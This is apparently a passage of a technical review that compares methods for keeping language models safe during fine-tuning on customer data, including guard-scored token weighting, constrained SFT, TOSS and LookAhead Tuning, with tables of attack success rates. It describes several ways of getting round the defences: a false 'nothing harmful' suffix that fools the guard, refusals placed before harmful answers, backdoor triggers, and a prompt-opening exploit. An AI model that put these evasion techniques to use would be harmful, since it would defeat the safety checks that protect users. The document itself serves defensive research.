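### An answer that turns harmful midway

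Peng and colleagues illustrate the score with an answer to a request for a script that exploits database vulnerabilities. The answer refuses, offers the script anyway, then refuses again. The score starts high, drops sharply at the offer and recovers during the second refusal.

The table works through a 20-token answer of this shape, using invented scores. The last column gives the solution to the equation above for a token with a probability of 0.001 under the aligned model.

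| Tokens | Content | Score | Cross-entropy weight | KL weight | Token settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Refusal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | nearly 1 |
| 6–10 | Turn to harmful instructions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.055 |
| 11–15 | Harmful instructions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.015 |
| 16–20 | Second refusal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

A filter would have to keep or discard all 20 tokens. Qi and colleagues' schedule would strongly constrain the first refusal, where this isn't needed, and barely constrain the harmful instructions.

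In the table, a token in the middle of the harmful text still becomes 15 times as likely as before, because the guard's classifications are never completely certain. With many harmful examples, such small increases could add up across the network's shared weights.

### Results on harmful data

Peng and colleagues ran most of their tests on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guard. GPT-4o judged the answers to harmful requests from HEx-PHI and AdvBench. The table converts their safety scores into attack success rates (ASRs) by counting every answer not judged safe, so the rates are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who count only answers given the top harm score. One experiment used only PureBad examples for training, and the other replaced 5% of GSM8K with them. "Filter" means standard SFT on the examples that the guard accepts. All figures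 are percentages.

| Training | All harmful, HEx-PHI ASR | All harmful, AdvBench ASR | 5% harmful, HEx-PHI ASR | 5% harmful, AdvBench ASR | 5% harmful, GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.8 | 24.5 | 9.8 | not given |
| Standard SFT | 95.2 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 32.98 |
| Filter | 43.6 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 44.8 | 34.65 |
| Constrained SFT | 64.2 | 48.5 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 12.36 |
| Dynamic safety shaping | 27.9 | 10.6 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 36.39 |

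On purely harmful data, dynamic shaping kept the ASR close to its original level. This is the easier of the two tests because a model can pass it by learning almost nothing. On the mixed dataset, where the method must separate good text from bad, dynamic shaping did better than every alternative on both safety and accuracy.

The ASR on the mixed dataset fell below that of the untouched model. The KL term can't explain this, since it only pulls the model towards its starting point. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the ASR on HEx-PHI from 14.5% to 28.8%, close to the original rate.

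The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the tables omit the model's GSM8K accuracy before fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports a baseline of 42.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, and if the two tests are comparable, every method here made the model worse at mathematics. Dynamic shaping did not reduce accuracy compared with standard SFT, but the results don't show that the customer gained anything from the training.

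The method also produced a lower ASR than standard SFT on other training data and on a larger model. Training on unsafe BeaverTails answers left an ASR of 24.5% on HEx-PHI, compared with 94.2% for standard SFT. In a backdoor attack with a trigger phrase, the ASR was 10.3%, compared with 69.1%. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on PureBad left an ASR of 20.0%, compared with 38.2% before fine-tuning and 96.1% after standard SFT.

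Dynamic shaping loses much of its advantage over the filter when the company adds trusted safety examples to the customer's data. When the customer's data was entirely harmful and these examples were added, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 8.5% for the filter and 7.0% for dynamic shaping. A company that already has good safety examples may find the filter sufficient, at least against attackers who do not try to deceive it.

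### When the guard is wrong

Guard models miss some harmful examples. On PureBad, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed 3% and Meta's Llama Guard-3-8B missed 18%. Filtering leaves the missed examples in the training data at full weight, and the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after training on the filtered data was 20.8% with Granite Guardian and 43.7% with Llama Guard.

An attacker can also make the guard miss harmful examples. When Peng and colleagues ended every harmful answer with a sentence claiming that it contained nothing harmful, Granite Guardian's miss rate rose to 34%. The ASR on AdvBench was then 85.2% with the filter and 15.4% with dynamic shaping. Dynamic shaping did better because the guard scores the harmful chunks before the false reassurance appears. Only the last chunks receive a high score, so the model learns mainly the suffix.

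Replacing the guard had little effect on dynamic shaping. These are the results on purely harmful data, in percent.

| Guard | Harmful examples missed | HEx-PHI ASR | AdvBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3 | 27.9 | 10.6 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3 | 27.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15 | 30.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18 | 24.5 | 9.8 |

The guard with the most misses produced the lowest ASR on both test sets, although Peng and colleagues write that safety correlates with the guard's miss rate. They also report a decline of 3.84 points under higher miss rates, but that figure is the AdvBench difference between the two Granite models, which have the same miss rate. A guard's miss rate on complete answers seems to be a poor guide to how well it scores partial ones. Llama Guard may flag the early chunks of an answer that it accepts as a whole.

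The opposite error, flagging harmless text, would stop a customer's model from learning parts of its task. Mathematics problems are easy to classify because they don't resemble harmful requests. Data about medicines or computer security could be much harder to classify, and Peng and colleagues don't report how often their guards flag harmless answers.

A more basic limit is that the method doesn't keep a model from accidentally losing its refusals when fine-tuned on data that look harmless, because the loss is ordinary cross-entropy when every score is close to 1. Peng and colleagues report a run with no harmful examples, but safety examples appear to have replaced them, so the run doesn't test an ordinary task alone. Their training also used a short warmup and a low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which would probably help with benign data under any loss.

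The guard model could miss identity-shifting data in the same way, since the examples contain no explicitly toxic text. Peng and colleagues did not test that attack.

### What the safety bound proves

Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on harm. Let $H(\pi)$ be the share of a model's responses that are harmful, $\varepsilon$ the average KL divergence between the fine-tuned and aligned models over whole responses, and $\delta$ the guard's worst miss rate on any harmful chunk. Then

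$$H(\pi_\theta) \le H(\pi_{\text{aligned}}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

The part of the bound without $\delta$ follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. It holds for every fine-tuned model, including one trained by standard SFT, and adding $\delta$ only loosens it. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the square root is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because $H$ cannot exceed 1. The divergence at a single position can be that large.

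The loss is not guaranteed to keep $\varepsilon$ small, which limits how far the theorem supports the method. The KL penalty applies only to the training answers, and it has almost no weight in chunks that the guard rates as safe. The evidence for dynamic shaping is therefore experimental.

### How it compares with constrained SFT

On purely harmful data, constrained SFT left Llama-3.2-1B with an attack success rate of 64.2% on HEx-PHI, compared with the 4% to 14% that Goel and colleagues reported for other models. On the mixed dataset, constrained SFT produced a less safe model than standard SFT did and lowered its score by about 10 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

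Peng and colleagues attribute the poor GSM8K score to the strong constraint on the first tokens. That constraint might stop a model from learning a new task, but it doesn't readily explain the loss of general knowledge the model already had. An unsuitable learning rate is a more likely cause. Peng and colleagues took each baseline's training settings from its released code, and the settings for constrained SFT were chosen for much larger models.

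They also give the constraint strength at the first token as 0.2, whereas Qi and colleagues used 0.5. If the experiments used 0.2, a first token that had become 100 times as likely would have kept a gradient weight of 0.57 instead of 0.18.

Peng and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat is fairer, because Qi and colleagues developed their settings on that model. After training on PureBad, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 87.3% with standard SFT, 13.3% with constrained SFT and 3.6% with dynamic shaping, compared with 2.7% before fine-tuning. Constrained SFT clearly works here. Peng and colleagues conclude that its constraint strengths need tuning for each model, which fits their own results better than those of Goel and colleagues.

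The most informative comparison uses an attack that doesn't depend on the opening tokens. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on a version of PureBad with a polite refusal before every harmful answer. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 95.5% with standard SFT, 94.2% with constrained SFT and 21.8% with dynamic shaping. The constrained model refused and then gave the instructions. Better tuning of the constraint strengths for the first five tokens could not have fixed this, because the refusal is longer than five tokens and the harmful text after it has a constraint strength of 0.1.

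### Scoring tokens without a guard

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, also choose tokens by content but replace the guard with two fine-tuned copies of the starting model. They train one copy on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the customer's task. Each training token receives the score

$$\log \pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

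A token with a probability of 0.2 under the harmful copy and 0.02 under the task copy scores 2.3. The method, called TOSS, ranks all tokens in the dataset and excludes the highest-scoring ones, a fixed share of the total, from the loss. Because the share is fixed, TOSS drops tokens even from a dataset that contains nothing harmful.

Li and colleagues first tried a simpler remedy, leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of training. This made the model safer on HEx-PHI than standard SFT did, but less useful on SlimOrca, a set of general instructions. They also compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the aligned and harmful models at each position. The largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues' work would suggest, but some later tokens also shifted noticeably. Both findings support choosing tokens by content, if the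 scores are accurate.

### Putting the opening into the prompt

LookAhead Tuning reduces the large early gradients of benign fine-tuning by making the opening of the response easy to predict. Its two variants differ in what the prompt reveals.

In the real-answer variant, Liu and colleagues add the words "The answer begins with:" to each training prompt, followed by the first six tokens of the answer. For the problem about Joy's reading speed, the prompt would end with "In one hour, there are". The answer stays the same. If the model gave the first token a probability of 0.001 without the hint and 0.9 with it, the loss there would fall from 6.9 to 0.1, and the gradient would shrink with it. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

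In the virtual-answer variant, the hint is a fixed phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", which Liu and colleagues also put at the start of the answer. The model can copy the phrase from the prompt, so its opening tokens again need little change. The hint does not reveal the real answer, which follows the phrase. The real answer's first token may still be unlikely and produce a large gradient, but a change at this later position is less likely to affect the first word of a refusal.

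The model is trained to produce the task's opening words only with a hint, but users' prompts contain no hint. The method relies on the rest of what the model learned carrying over to these prompts.

Liu and colleagues describe the hint as an implicit version of constrained SFT, with a strong constraint on the early tokens and none later. The formula they use to make this connection is not the loss of Qi and colleagues, and it fails as printed. It is

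$$-\sum_t \max\!\left(0,\; \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta_t \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so at $\beta_t = 0$ the loss is always zero and the model would learn nothing, whereas they say this setting gives ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is still a reasonable analogy, because both methods shrink the gradients at the opening of the response. Constrained SFT does so after a token has become more likely than before, while the hint does so from the first step.

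### Divergence, safety and task scores

Liu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between fine-tuned and original models on HEx-PHI. LookAhead Tuning clearly reduced it over the first two and four tokens compared with standard SFT, but at six and eight tokens the divergence was similar to that of the other methods. Editing ordinary task prompts thus kept the opening predictions closer to the original model's on harmful requests not seen in training, as the method requires.

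The experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for three passes over GSM8K or Samsum. The comparison also includes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an earlier method in which the model rewrites each training answer in its own words before learning from it. "Prefilled" means that the researchers supplied the first three tokens of a harmful answer. All figures are percentages, and an answer counts as harmful only if it receives the top harm score.

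| Training | GSM8K, ASR | GSM8K, prefilled ASR | GSM8K, utility | Samsum, ASR | Samsum, prefilled ASR | Samsum, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Standard SFT | 3.3 | 53.0 | 42.9 | 30.9 | 69.4 | 52.7 |
| SDFT | 3.9 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| Constrained SFT | 1.2 | 49.7 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 50.1 |
| LookAhead, real answer | 1.5 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 5.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
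| LookAhead, virtual answer | 0.6 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 3.3 | 43.3 | 51.7 |

The virtual-answer variant did better than constrained SFT in every column. On GSM8K it lost 13% of the gain from fine-tuning, compared with 29% for the real-answer variant and 45% for constrained SFT. SDFT protected similarly well against prefilling but lost more than half of the gain on GSM8K and about 80% on Samsum, where the model's own summaries evidently differ greatly from the reference summaries.

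Most of LookAhead Tuning's improvement in ordinary ASR comes from Samsum. Warmup alone did about as well there in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so LookAhead Tuning may add little on that dataset. Its results with prefilled openings are more distinctive, but even the better variant gave fully harmful answers to at least 37.6% of requests, about four times the original rate.

Previewing more tokens of the real answer made the model safer but lowered its task score. In the extreme case, where the prompt contained the whole answer, the model could reach a low loss just by copying, which would barely change its refusals and teach it almost nothing about the task.

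The wording of the virtual phrase hardly matters. A different sensible sentence worked about as well, and a string of random letters did only slightly worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model something to copy at the start of its response, not from the phrase's helpful tone.

The edited examples train the model to begin its answer as the prompt specifies, and a user could exploit this by adding "The answer begins with: Sure, here is" to a harmful request. Liu and colleagues tested openings placed in the response but not openings requested in the prompt, so this side effect needs testing.

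### What each method needs

| Method | Needed besides the customer's data | What it protects | Data it is built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained SFT | The aligned model's probability for each training token | The first five positions, and the rest weakly | Harmful or benign |
| PACT | The aligned model during training; its base model and harmful questions to find the words | 50 words at every position | Harmful or benign |
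| Dynamic safety shaping | A guard model and the aligned model | Any chunk that the guard scores as unsafe | Harmful or mixed |
| TOSS | Harmful examples, good task examples and a model trained on each | High-scoring tokens at any position | Harmful or mixed |
| LookAhead, real answer | Edited prompts | About the first six tokens | Benign |
| LookAhead, virtual answer | Edited prompts and answers | The opening, which the fixed phrase fills | Benign |

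The guard needs to score the dataset only once, before training. On eight A40 GPUs, Peng and colleagues took about 0.25 minutes to score 100 GSM8K examples in five-token chunks, or roughly 19 minutes for the full training set of 7,500. Scoring every token would take almost five times as long, and it lowered the ASR on HEx-PHI only from 29.4% to 26.4% in a test with the misleading suffix. The KL penalty is the larger recurring overhead because, unlike constrained SFT, it needs the aligned model's full next-token distribution.

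LookAhead Tuning needs neither model and increased the computation by only 2% to 4%. It changes only the training examples, so customers can apply it themselves on a service that does not let them choose the loss. For the same reason, it is a weak defence against hostile customers. A company could add the hints on its own servers, but the loss would still train the model at full strength on everything after the hint in a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues tested only harmless training data, so it is unknown how much of its safety a model would keep after training on harmful data.
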